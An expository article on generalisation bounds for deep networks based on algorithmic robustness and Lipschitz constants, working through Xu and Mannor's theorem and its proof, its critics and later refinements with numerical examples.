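# Generalisation bounds for deep networks from robustness and Lipschitz constants: Xu and Mannor, Sokolic et al. and their critics

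## Generalisation error, and why sensitivity to small input changes should matter for it

Generalisation error is the gap between a model's average loss on new data and its average loss on its training set. A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this gap. Some of these theorems rely on the idea that if a network's loss barely changes when an input moves a little, the network should handle a new input close to a training input about as well as the training input itself. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) turned this idea into a theorem about learning algorithms in general, and *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) applied it to deep networks. Both results have had critics, some of whom have since proved better bounds of the same kind.

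### Training loss and expected loss

A training set consists of $n$ examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each an input $x$ with a label $y$. The theory takes them to be independent samples from one unknown distribution. A loss function $\ell(f, z)$ scores the network $f$ on the example $z$, with zero for a perfect answer. For classification the simplest choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so that its average is an error rate. Two averages matter:

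$$\text{training loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f, z_i), \qquad \text{expected loss} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\ell(f, z).$$

Generalisation error is the absolute difference between them. (Xu and Mannor use the phrase for the expected loss itself, while Sokolić and colleagues use it for the gap, which is the meaning here.)

Nobody can compute the expected loss exactly, because nobody knows the distribution. Practitioners estimate it on a held-out test set, which is usually good enough if they only want a number. A bound is interesting mainly because it explains which properties of the network or the data keep the gap small. Training loss alone explains very little. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*, a survey by Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018), describes experiments in which image networks reached zero training error on randomly assigned labels. With ten classes and random labels,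 no network can beat 90% error on new data, so the gap is 0.9. Networks of the same design generalise well when trained on the true labels.

### What a probabilistic bound looks like

The training set is a random sample and might be a freak one, so bounds come with a confidence level: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, the gap is at most so much. The easiest case is a classifier that someone fixed before looking at any data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, then gives

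$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 raises it only to 1.9 points. But the inequality does not apply to a trained network on its own training set, because training has fitted the network to those examples, and every theory of generalisation has to account for that dependence.

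Generalisation bounds are often too large to be useful. A bound of 300% on the error rate, for example, is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Than and Phan (2025) write in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that the classical approaches, including robustness, typically give vacuous bounds for modern networks. Useful bounds do now exist, and Than and Phan obtain them for 30 unmodified networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For one large network with a validation error of 20%, the bound is 30%. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain a bound of 23.1% on ImageNet for a classifier whose measured error is 20.9%. The classifier gives each image the majority label among its nearest neighbours in a reference set, with distance measured in the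 features of a frozen, pretrained network. The bound is computed from about 10,000 images outside the reference set, so it closely resembles a test-set estimate.

A non-vacuous bound can still be uninformative, though. Göring and colleagues also ran an untrained network with random weights, and its ImageNet bound was 99.4%, which is non-vacuous only because it is below 100%.

### Stretching: the Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian

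To say that a network is insensitive to small changes we need a measure of sensitivity. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, that is, the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all } u, v,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is ordinary straight-line length. Take the map $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1^2,\; x_2/2)$ on the unit square. It halves vertical distances everywhere. Horizontal distances shrink almost to nothing near the left edge and nearly double near the right edge. No pair of points ends up more than twice as far apart, and some pairs come as close to that as you like, so $L = 2$.

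The local Lipschitz constant is the same factor taken over a small region. Inside a ball of radius 0.1 around the point $(0.2, 0.5)$, $x_1$ never exceeds 0.3, so the local constant is 0.6. This difference matters later because the argument needs insensitivity only near the training points.

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at one point. For the map above it is

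$$J(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 2x_1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, is 0.5 at $(0.2, 0.5)$ and 2 at $(1, 0.5)$. The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is the largest absolute value of its entries, but this isn't true of matrices in general. For example, the 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are all 1 has spectral norm 2, which it attains by sending $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$.

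Sokolić and colleagues write the change in the output between $u$ and $v$ as the average Jacobian on the segment from $u$ to $v$, multiplied by $v - u$. The distance between the two outputs is therefore at most the distance between $u$ and $v$ times the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on that segment. Over a convex region (one that contains the segment between any two of its points), the largest spectral norm equals the Lipschitz constant.

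An obvious way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to bound each layer's constant and multiply the results. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that the product is always a valid upper bound. It can be a loose one, however. If one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, each has Lipschitz constant 2 and the product is 4. But together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

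### Counting cells

The covering number of a set is the least number of balls of a given radius needed to cover it. It is easiest to picture with square cells. Cells of side $r = 0.1$ cover the unit square in a 10-by-10 grid, which makes 100 of them. Halve the side and there are 400. For a unit cube in $k$ dimensions, each of the $k$ axes splits into $1/r$ intervals, and every combination of intervals is a cell, so the count is

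$$\left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{k}.$$

No arrangement of such cells can cover the cube with fewer, since each has volume $r^k$ and the cube has volume 1. Using round balls instead changes the base of the power but not the exponent.

That exponent is the main problem with the approach. At $r = 0.1$, a ten-dimensional cube already has ten billion cells. A small 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, which gives $10^{784}$ cells, while training sets contain some tens of thousands of images. The approach may still work because real data do not fill the cube. For example, the diagonal of the unit square is one-dimensional, and 10 of the 100 cells cover it. Sokolić and colleagues apply the same idea to a $k$-dimensional manifold (a smooth, possibly curved surface inside the larger space), which about $(C/\rho)^k$ balls of radius $\rho$ can cover. Here $C$ depends on the shape of the manifold, and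 $k$ is the intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the data vary locally.

### A worked picture

Suppose that inputs are points in the unit square and that each is red or blue. The network has a loss of 0.02 on a red training point at $(0.30, 0.40)$. A new red point lies at $(0.33, 0.44)$, which is 0.05 away. If the loss for a red label has Lipschitz constant 2 as a function of the input, we know without testing the new point that the loss on it is at most $0.02 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.12$.

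The argument would not work if the new point were blue, because a network that is confidently right about a red point is probably confidently wrong about a blue one next to it. So the cells must separate points by label as well as location. With squares of side 0.1 and two colours, there are $K = 200$ cells. Two points in the same cell are at most 0.141 apart, and their losses differ by at most 0.28.

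Xu and Mannor call a learning algorithm $(K, \varepsilon)$-robust if the input-label space can be divided into $K$ cells, fixed before seeing the data, so that the loss at any point differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from the loss at any training point in the same cell. In the picture, $\varepsilon = 0.28$. Their theorem bounds the generalisation error by $\varepsilon$ plus a term that grows with $K$ and shrinks with the number of training points $n$.

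Shrinking the cells reduces one term of the bound but increases the other. Cells of side 0.01 bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.028 but raise $K$ to 20,000, so with 1,000 training points, for example, at least 19,000 cells are empty. A new point that falls in an empty cell has no training point there to be compared with. The argument gives a useful bound only if some cell size keeps both terms small for a real network on real data.

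The 0-1 loss needs a slightly different condition, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. The network's decision must instead stay the same within some distance of each training point. This distance is the input margin $\gamma$, which Sokolić and colleagues bound through the Jacobian.

### How this differs from complexity and stability

The oldest way to handle the dependence between network and data is to bound the gap for every function in the hypothesis class, the set of functions that training could return. The bound then holds for whichever function training returns, but it depends on how rich the class is. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the class can attach labels in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because a line can split three points that are not in a row however one labels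 them, and no four points allow this. Jakubovitz and colleagues cite a VC bound for common deep networks that grows like the number of layers times the number of parameters. Since these networks usually have more parameters than training examples, the resulting bound is vacuous. Robustness arguments concern only the function that training returned, so their bounds depend on the size of the data space, through $K$, instead of the number of parameters.

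Stability is closer to robustness and easier to confuse with it. An algorithm is stable if deleting or swapping one training example barely changes the trained function's loss at a given point. Robustness instead concerns how much the loss of a single trained function differs between two points.

An example from Xu and Mannor shows that a learning method can be robust but unstable. The method divides the input space into fixed cells and gives each cell the majority label, $+1$ or $-1$, of its training points. The prediction is constant within each cell, so the method is robust with $\varepsilon = 0$. But if a cell contains a single training point, labelled $-1$, deleting that point flips the whole cell to $+1$ under their tie-breaking rule. The method is therefore as unstable as possible in the worst case.

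An algorithm can also be stable without being robust. One that ignores the data and always returns the same wildly oscillating function is perfectly stable and not robust at all, yet its generalisation error is tiny by the Hoeffding calculation above. So robustness in the $(K, \varepsilon)$ sense is not necessary for a small generalisation error. Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker version, which compares average losses over whole samples, is necessary and sufficient for generalisation as $n$ grows.

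### Robustness to attack is something else

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the network misclassifies it. Most people who work on neural networks now call a network robust if such attacks seldom fool it. Xu and Mannor use the word differently. They study average performance on ordinary new data, with no attacker present.

The two senses of robustness overlap in one respect, because the $(K, \varepsilon)$ definition takes the worst point in each cell, and that point may well be adversarial if the space of examples includes adversarial inputs. Under the 0-1 loss, a single adversarial input in the cell of a correctly classified training image makes $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound vacuous. Yet networks that are easy to fool generalise well, which seems to refute the idea that robustness explains generalisation.

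One reply is that adversarial inputs lie outside the space of examples. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset of transformed letters for which they knew the data manifold exactly. Projecting adversarial images back onto the manifold almost always recovered the original test image, so the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They also found misclassified images on the manifold, but these were much harder to find and amount to ordinary generalisation errors. On this account the theory needs robustness only along the manifold. For real photographs, though, the manifold is unknown, and Stutz and colleagues had to approximate it.

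Zahavy, Kang and colleagues, including Xu and Mannor, replied in *Ensemble Robustness and Generalization of Stochastic Deep Learning Algorithms* (2016). Because training is random, they average the worst change in loss within a cell over many training runs. This average correlated strongly with generalisation error across small networks on two sets of character images, with five trained networks per configuration. The resulting bound is weak, however. With losses between 0 and 1, an average change of only 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, their theorem still allows a gap of about 45 percentage points, however large $n$ is. They present the theorem as an explanation and say it is not a tight guarantee.

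### Where the idea came from

This approach comes from robust optimisation, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski developed in the late 1990s to choose the decision that does best in the worst case when the data are uncertain. In 2009 Xu and co-workers showed that two standard methods, the support vector machine (a classifier that seeks a wide margin) and the lasso (linear regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients), already do this by minimising the training loss under the worst small disturbance of the training examples. Xu and Mannor's 2010 paper generalised this idea and treated neural networks as one example among several, with an $\varepsilon$ that includes a factor for each layer and so can grow exponentially with depth. Sokolić and colleagues replaced the product of these factors with the network's Jacobian near the training points.

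The dependence on $K$ remained for more than a decade, until Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced $K$, up to a logarithmic factor, with the number of cells that contain at least one training point. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, proved that where classes overlap, $\varepsilon$ equals 1 under the 0-1 loss even for the best possible classifier, and they replaced the worst cell with an average over cells. Than and Phan kept the cells but removed $\varepsilon$, which gave the bound behind the 30% certificate on ImageNet.

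## Xu and Mannor's theorem and its proof

Anyone could have drawn the squares in the picture of red and blue points before seeing a single example, and the formal definition keeps that requirement. Let $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ be the training set and $f_S$ the function that a learning algorithm returns from it. Xu and Mannor call the algorithm $(K, \varepsilon)$-robust if there are $K$ disjoint cells $C_1, \dots, C_K$, together making up the whole space of labelled examples, such that for every training set $S$, every training point $z_j$ and every example $z$ in the same cell as $z_j$,

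$$|\ell(f_S, z_j) - \ell(f_S, z)| \le \varepsilon(S).$$

The cells must be the same for all training sets, but $\varepsilon$ may vary with the training set. One algorithm can therefore be very robust on cleanly separated data and hardly robust on messy data. Since one of the two points has to be a training point, the definition does not constrain the function in cells without training points.

The simplest example is a classifier whose decision stays the same up to a distance $\gamma$ from each training point. Cover the inputs with balls of radius $\gamma/2$, assign each overlap to one of the balls, and split each resulting cell by label. Two inputs in the same cell are at most $\gamma$ apart. A training point and any other example in its cell therefore have the same label and get the same prediction, so $\varepsilon = 0$ under the 0-1 loss. With two labels, $K$ is twice the covering number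 at radius $\gamma/2$.

The definition allows cells to be large, irregular or disconnected. For example, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same wildly oscillating classifier fails the condition for square cells of any practical size. Under the 0-1 loss, it still satisfies the condition with two cells, one for the examples the classifier gets right and one for those it gets wrong. This partition is allowed because the classifier is fixed before the data are drawn. In practice people use small balls or squares, because nobody knows in advance which examples a trained network will get right.

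### The bound

Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and $M$ and that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Theorem 3 of the 2010 paper (Theorem 1 in the 2012 journal version) is that a $(K, \varepsilon)$-robust algorithm satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(f_S, z) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(f_S, z_j)\right| \;\le\; \varepsilon(S) + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

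In the picture, $K = 200$ and $\varepsilon = 0.28$. With $M = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 training points, the square root is 0.53 and the whole bound is 0.81. With 100,000 points, the square root falls to 0.053 and the bound to 0.33, most of which is $\varepsilon$. At that sample size, reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 raises the square root only to 0.054, but increasing the number of cells to 20,000 raises it to 0.53. The square root exceeds 1 whenever $n$ is below about $1.39K$, so the theorem gives no information about a loss between 0 and 1 unless the training points outnumber the cells.

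### Splitting the error by cell

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a new example falls in cell $C_i$, and $q_i$ the fraction of the training set that fell there. Let $a_i$ be the average loss of $f_S$ on new examples from $C_i$, and $b_i$ its average loss on the training points in $C_i$. The expected loss is $\sum_i p_i a_i$ and the training loss is $\sum_i q_i b_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_i q_i a_i$ gives

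$$\text{expected loss} - \text{training loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i\,(a_i - b_i) \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - q_i)\,a_i.$$

The first sum is there because the function does a little better or worse on new points than on the training points in the same cell. The second is there because the sample has too many points in some cells and too few in others. Here is a case with two cells:

| | Cell A | Cell B |
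|---|---|---|
| Probability of the cell, $p_i$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the training set, $q_i$ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Average loss on new points, $a_i$ | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average loss on training points, $b_i$ | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The expected loss is 0.26 and the training loss is 0.219. The first sum contributes 0.001 to the gap of 0.041, and the second contributes 0.040 because the sample contained too few points from the cell where the function has high loss.

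Robustness bounds the first sum. The loss at a training point is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at every other example in its cell, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the cell's average loss, so $|a_i - b_i| \le \varepsilon$. The weights $q_i$ add up to 1, so the first sum is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value.

For the second sum the proof uses only that no $a_i$ exceeds $M$, which gives

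$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - q_i)\,a_i\right| \le M\sum_{i=1}^{K}|p_i - q_i|.$$

This also covers empty cells, for which $q_i = 0$, by assuming the largest possible loss on every new example that lands in one.

The last step is loose by a factor of 2. The $p_i$ and the $q_i$ each sum to 1, so subtracting $M/2$ from every $a_i$ leaves the second sum unchanged, and no coefficient then exceeds $M/2$ in absolute value. In the example with $M = 1$, the second sum is 0.04, the sharper bound is 0.1 and the bound in the proof is 0.2. The sharper bound halves the theorem's square-root term but doesn't change its dependence on $K$ and $n$.

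### Cell frequencies and cell probabilities

What remains is $\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$, the total gap between cell frequencies and cell probabilities. Xu and Mannor take the limit on it from a textbook, where it appears as the Bretagnolle-Huber-Carol inequality:

$$\Pr\left\{\sum_{i=1}^{K}|p_i - q_i| \ge \lambda\right\} \le 2^K e^{-n\lambda^2/2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives exactly the square root in the theorem.

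The factor $2^K$ counts sets of cells. Some cells hold a larger fraction of the training points than their probability, and others hold a smaller one. The fractions and the probabilities each sum to 1, so the total excess equals the total shortage, and the sum of the absolute gaps is twice the total excess. In the table, cell A has an excess of 0.1 and the sum is 0.2. So the sum can reach $\lambda$ only if some union of cells holds a fraction of the training points that exceeds its probability by at least $\lambda/2$.

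Each training point either falls in a given union of cells or does not, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. The probability that the fraction of training points in that union exceeds the union's probability by at least $\lambda/2$ is at most $e^{-2n(\lambda/2)^2} = e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$. We don't know in advance which union will have such an excess, so the proof must cover all of them. Each of the $K$ cells is either in a union or out of it, which gives $2^K$ unions. Summing the bound over these unions shows that the probability of an excess in at least one is at most $2^K e^{-n\lambda^2/2}$.

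With 200 cells there are about $10^{60}$ unions, but the number enters through its logarithm, so $n\lambda^2/2$ only has to reach $200\ln 2 \approx 139$, plus 3 for a confidence of 95%. In their proof for dependent samples, Xu and Mannor do write out the union over sets of cells, but they equate the sum of the gaps with the largest excess and so miss a factor of 2. Their result still holds, because the previous step was loose by the same factor.

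A cruder method is to control each cell separately and add up the results. *On the Concentration of Empirical Means on the Simplex* (2026) derives the limit $2K e^{-2n\lambda^2/K^2}$ this way. The method covers only $2K$ events, but it needs every cell to be accurate to within $\lambda/K$. For 200 cells and 100,000 points, it guarantees only that the total gap is at most 1.34, and the gap can never exceed 2. The union over sets of cells gives 0.053.

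A sharper inequality cannot remove $K$ when the data are spread evenly over the cells. If all cells are equally likely, a cell's frequency typically differs from its probability by about $0.8/\sqrt{Kn}$, and $K$ such errors add up to about $0.8\sqrt{K/n}$. For the same 200 cells and 100,000 points this comes to 0.036, so the guarantee of 0.053 is already fairly tight. Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, conclude that the total deviation always scales with the square root of the number of outcomes. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, obtain tighter inequalities for it, but these still depend on $K$ for evenly spread data. There is much to gain only when a few cells hold most of the probability, and Kawaguchi and colleagues exploited this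 case.

### One random event for all functions

The inequality above is the only probabilistic step in the proof, and it does not involve $f_S$. Whether the cell frequencies are close to the cell probabilities depends on the data and on a partition fixed in advance. If they are close, the rest of the proof is arithmetic that works for any function. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds simultaneously for all functions with losses between 0 and $M$, each with its own $\varepsilon$. It therefore covers whichever of these functions training picks, however often training uses the data.

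The proof needs only the $\varepsilon$ of the network that training actually produced. This answers an objection from Than and colleagues, who point out that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, returns a different network on each run. They conclude that $\varepsilon$ must cover the worst run, which nobody could compute. The definition can be read that way.

The bound also holds with the largest loss of $f_S$ itself in place of $M$. That is the factor in front of the sum until the last line of the proof, which replaces it with a limit for the whole hypothesis class. Kawaguchi and colleagues count the smaller factor among the improvements in their own bound, though it already follows from the original proof. The smaller factor matters for losses such as cross-entropy, which are unbounded over all possible networks but bounded for a particular network on a bounded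 set of inputs.

Xu and Mannor state a version for all functions in the journal paper, as Corollary 3. It replaces the loss at each training point with the worst loss in that point's cell:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\ell(f,z) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\;\max_{z \text{ in the cell of } z_j}\ell(f,z) + M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The printed formula has the training loss on the left, which would make it trivially true, but the proof gives it for the expected loss. Only the first term on the right depends on $f$, so it makes sense to minimise that term during training. Minimising it is a robust optimisation problem of the kind the theory started from.

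Because the theorem covers all functions, its second term does not depend on which functions the algorithm can return. Half the sum of the gaps is the total variation distance between the two sets of cell weights. *How Does Independence Help Generalization* (2022) explains that this distance bounds the difference between the two averages for all functions with values between 0 and 1 at once. The theorem therefore allows for the worst function that is constant on each cell, even if the algorithm only ever returns straight lines.

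Xu and Mannor acknowledge that, for support vector machines and the lasso, their bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, while VC bounds grow linearly. This is because the robustness argument uses the smoothness of these methods but ignores their linearity. The classifier that takes a majority vote in each cell has no such structure, since it can return any labelling of the cells. An excess error of order $\sqrt{K/n}$ is known to be the best general guarantee for this method. Xu and Mannor suggest that robustness is the right tool for algorithms that lack properties such as sparsity, stability or a small VC dimension.

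Xu and Mannor also compare their bound favourably with an older one by Bartlett (1998) for an arbitrary classifier with a margin. Bartlett's bound contains a covering number $d$ at the much finer radius $\gamma/16$, along with two logarithmic factors. Suppose that the covering number at radius $\gamma/2$ is 100, which makes $K = 200$, and that $n = 100{,}000$. Even if $d$ were also only 100, Bartlett's extra term would be 0.77, against 0.053 for Xu and Mannor's. They note that later work had already removed a logarithmic factor from the older bound for boosting and neural networks.

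The lecture notes *how to generalize algorithmically* (2018) give a short proof of the theorem but describe it as a "pretty weak bound" in any situation of interest, although the framework itself is attractive. That criticism is hard to dispute for high-dimensional data.

The proof is simple enough to carry over easily to other settings. Xu and Mannor adapt it to quantiles of the loss, such as the median, and to training samples from a Markov chain, in which each example depends on the one before. If new data come from a different distribution than the training data, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the bound grows only by the total absolute difference between the cell probabilities under the two distributions.

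### Why the cells must come before the data

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a union of cells that does not depend on the sample. If the cells may depend on it, the theorem is false, as an example with two cells shows. Suppose a function has memorised the training set, with loss 0 on every training point and loss 1 everywhere else, and the distribution is continuous, so that new examples never coincide with old ones. One cell contains the training points and the other contains everything else. The loss is constant on each cell, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and $K = 2$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the formula would give a gap of at most 0.03, but the true gap is 1 because the first cell contains the whole training set and has probability zero.

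Fixing the cells completely is inconvenient, though. The natural cell size for a classifier with a margin is the margin, and nobody knows the margin before training. Corollary 4 of the 2010 paper is a way round this. Write down, before seeing the data, one partition for each value of $K$, and allow the partition with $K$ cells a failure probability of $\delta/(K(K+1))$. The fractions $\frac12, \frac16, \frac1{12}, \dots$ add up to 1, so the chance that the bound fails for any partition on the list is at most $\delta$. It is then legitimate to look at the trained function and pick the best one. With $R(K, \delta)$ for the second term of Theorem 3 (the square root times $M$), the result is

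$$\text{gap} \le \inf_{K \ge 1}\left[\varepsilon_K(S) + R\!\left(K, \tfrac{\delta}{K(K+1)}\right)\right].$$

The smaller failure probability adds only $2\ln(K(K+1))$ to the numerator under the root, so choosing $K$ after seeing the data loosens the bound very little. For 200 cells and 100,000 points, the root rises from 0.053 to 0.055, because $\ln K$ is small compared with $K$. Sometimes the extra term isn't needed. In linear regression with absolute error as the loss and a cap $c$ on the length of the weight vector, cells of diameter $r$ in both input and label give $\varepsilon = (c+1)r$ for every training set. The best $K$ can then be calculated before any data arrive, and Corollary 5 drops the extra logarithm.

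The cells may also depend on data outside the sample used for the bound. Kawaguchi and colleagues set aside most of the training images as unlabelled data and assigned every input to the cell of its nearest set-aside image. For most of their datasets, they kept 5,000 labelled examples for the bound. The bound is still valid because the cells are independent of those 5,000 examples, but the images that define the cells no longer count towards $n$.

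None of this covers cells defined by the labelled training points. Xu and Mannor left that case as an open problem, with nearest-neighbour classification as the example. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point, so the regions where its prediction is constant change with the training set, and no fixed partition fits them. They wrote that their proof did not extend straightforwardly to this case and asked whether a meaningful bound was possible. In 2012 they added that partitions that adapt to the data might give tighter bounds and close the gap to VC theory for methods such as the lasso.

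The memorising function shows that a bound in terms of $K$ and $\varepsilon$ alone is false, so any positive answer must limit how the cells can depend on the data. Kawaguchi and colleagues present their theorem as the solution of the open problem. It solves the part about the size of $K$, but it still requires the cells to be independent of the labelled training data, so it does not address the question about nearest neighbours.

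### When some training points fail

Under the 0-1 loss, $\varepsilon = 1$ if the decision boundary crosses even one cell that contains a training point, because $\varepsilon$ must bound the change in loss within the cell of every training point.

Than and colleagues take their result on overlapping classes to hold for every finite partition, which is too strong. The best possible classifier depends on the distribution and not on the sample, so one can use it to split the examples into two cells, those it gets right and those it gets wrong, which gives $\varepsilon = 0$. Their criticism is fair for cells that one could draw without already knowing that classifier, because where classes overlap, the boundary runs through regions full of data and will cross some occupied cells however small they are.

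Xu and Mannor had a partial remedy in the 2010 paper. They call an algorithm $(K, \varepsilon, \hat n)$-pseudo-robust if the condition holds for $\hat n$ of the $n$ training points and may fail for the rest. Theorem 12 then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and with the same $R(K,\delta)$ as above,

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{\hat n}{n}\,\varepsilon(S) + \frac{n-\hat n}{n}\,M + R(K,\delta).$$

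The proof differs only in the first of the two sums. A training point that satisfies the condition still contributes at most $\varepsilon/n$, and one that fails it contributes at most $M/n$, because the losses lie between 0 and $M$.

Suppose a classifier has 100,000 training points in 200 cells, and its decision boundary crosses cells containing 4,000 of these points. Under the 0-1 loss, the original theorem gives a bound of $1 + 0.053$, which is vacuous. For the other 96,000 points $\varepsilon = 0$, so pseudo-robustness bounds the gap by $0.04 + 0.053$, or 9.3 percentage points. The bound doesn't require specifying in advance which points will fail, again because the random event concerns only the cells.

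For the 0-1 loss, the bound's term for failing points equals the cell-by-cell average that Than and colleagues later used in place of the worst cell. Each cell's $\varepsilon_i$ is then either 0 or 1, so the average $\sum_i q_i\varepsilon_i$ is the share of training points in cells where $\varepsilon_i = 1$. Their version improves the bound when the loss can also take values between 0 and 1.

In both versions, the condition is hard to check in practice. Whether a training point satisfies it depends on the loss at every example in its cell, and testing finitely many inputs cannot verify this. A Lipschitz constant provides the guarantee needed by bounding how much the function can change between tested inputs.

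### Is robustness necessary?

Xu and Mannor conclude from the equivalence between weak robustness and generalisation that robustness is a fundamental property of any learning algorithm that works. Whether this follows depends on the definition of weak robustness.

Let $f_n$ be the function that the algorithm returns from the first $n$ examples of an infinite training sequence. The algorithm is weakly robust if there are sets $D_n$ of samples of size $n$ that satisfy two conditions. The probability that a fresh sample of size $n$ falls in $D_n$ tends to 1, and the largest difference between the average loss of $f_n$ on a sample in $D_n$ and the training loss of $f_n$ tends to 0. By Theorem 18, an algorithm is weakly robust if and only if its generalisation error tends to 0.

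This definition doesn't use cells or distances. The sets $D_n$ can be anything, and one may choose them after seeing $f_n$. The obvious choice for $D_n$ is the set of all samples on which the average loss of $f_n$ is close to its training loss. Weak robustness then requires that, with probability tending to 1, the loss on a fresh test set of size $n$ is close to the training loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, the loss on a large fresh test set is also close to the expected loss.

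The theorem is correct, but it adds almost nothing to the definition. It restates generalisation with a large test set in place of the expected loss, and the only evident way to check that an algorithm is weakly robust is to find out whether it generalises. *Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning* (2012) extends the equivalence to algorithms that learn a distance function.

The usual notion of stability also restates generalisation, as *how to generalize algorithmically* notes, but it is useful because it turns the question into one about the effect of a single training example, which one can often answer by studying the algorithm. Weak robustness does not make the question easier in this way. Xu and Mannor contrast it with an earlier characterisation of learnability, which requires one rate of convergence for all distributions and, in supervised learning, holds only for classes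 of finite VC dimension. Weak robustness applies more widely because it requires convergence only for the distribution at hand.

The step from there to "robustness is fundamental" fails if an algorithm can generalise without being $(K,\varepsilon)$-robust. The oscillating classifier is robust with two cells, so it is not a counterexample, but the following algorithm is. Suppose inputs are uniform on the unit interval and all have the same label. The algorithm returns a classifier that labels the first training point correctly, gets every other input within a billionth of that point wrong, and is right everywhere else. Its error rate on new data is about two in a billion. Yet for any finite number of cells fixed in advance, the cell containing the first training point almost surely also contains inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so $\varepsilon = 1$.

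## From a Lipschitz constant to a rate in the number of training points

We can get from a Lipschitz constant to $(K,\varepsilon)$-robustness using Theorem 14 of Xu and Mannor. Suppose the loss at each training point differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from the loss at any example within distance $\gamma$ of it. The algorithm is then $(N(\gamma/2), \varepsilon)$-robust, where $N(\gamma/2)$ is the covering number of the space of labelled examples at radius $\gamma/2$. The cells come from a cover by balls, as for the classifier with an input margin, but $\gamma$ is now a cell width we can choose.

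If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, two examples at distance $\gamma$ differ in loss by at most $L\gamma$. The algorithm is therefore $(N(\gamma/2), L\gamma)$-robust for every $\gamma > 0$ (Example 4), and each width gives its own bound:

$$\text{gap} \le L\gamma + M\sqrt{\frac{2N(\gamma/2)\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Theorem 14 only compares training points with their neighbours, so $L$ can be the largest local Lipschitz constant over balls of radius $\gamma$ around the training points.

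### Choosing the width

Narrower cells make $\varepsilon$ smaller and $K$ larger. For the red and blue points, with $L = 2$ and 100,000 training points, squares of side 0.1 gave a bound of 0.33, most of which was $\varepsilon$. With squares of side 1/23, there are 1,058 cells, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.123, the square-root term rises to 0.121, and the bound is 0.244.

To find the best width in general, suppose the data are $k$-dimensional and $N(\gamma/2) = (2C/\gamma)^k$. The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so

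$$\text{gap} \le L\gamma + B\gamma^{-k/2} + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad B = M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2\,(2C)^k}{n}}.$$

The last term does not involve $\gamma$. The derivative of the other two is zero when $L = \frac{k}{2}B\gamma^{-k/2-1}$, which gives

$$\gamma^* = \left(\frac{kB}{2L}\right)^{2/(k+2)}.$$

At this width the second term is $2/k$ times the first, so in high dimensions most of the bound is $L\gamma$. The two terms add up to

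$$\left(1+\frac{2}{k}\right)(2CL)^{k/(k+2)}\left(\frac{k^2M^2\ln 2}{2n}\right)^{1/(k+2)}.$$

The two-coloured square needs $(2/\gamma)^2$ cells, so $C = 1$ and $k = 2$, and the formula gives 0.244 again.

The bound therefore scales as $L^{k/(k+2)}\,n^{-1/(k+2)}$, so halving it takes $2^{k+2}$ times as many training points, which is 16 times as many at $k = 2$ and 4,096 at $k = 10$. Halving the error of a test-set estimate takes only 4 times as many test points in any dimension.

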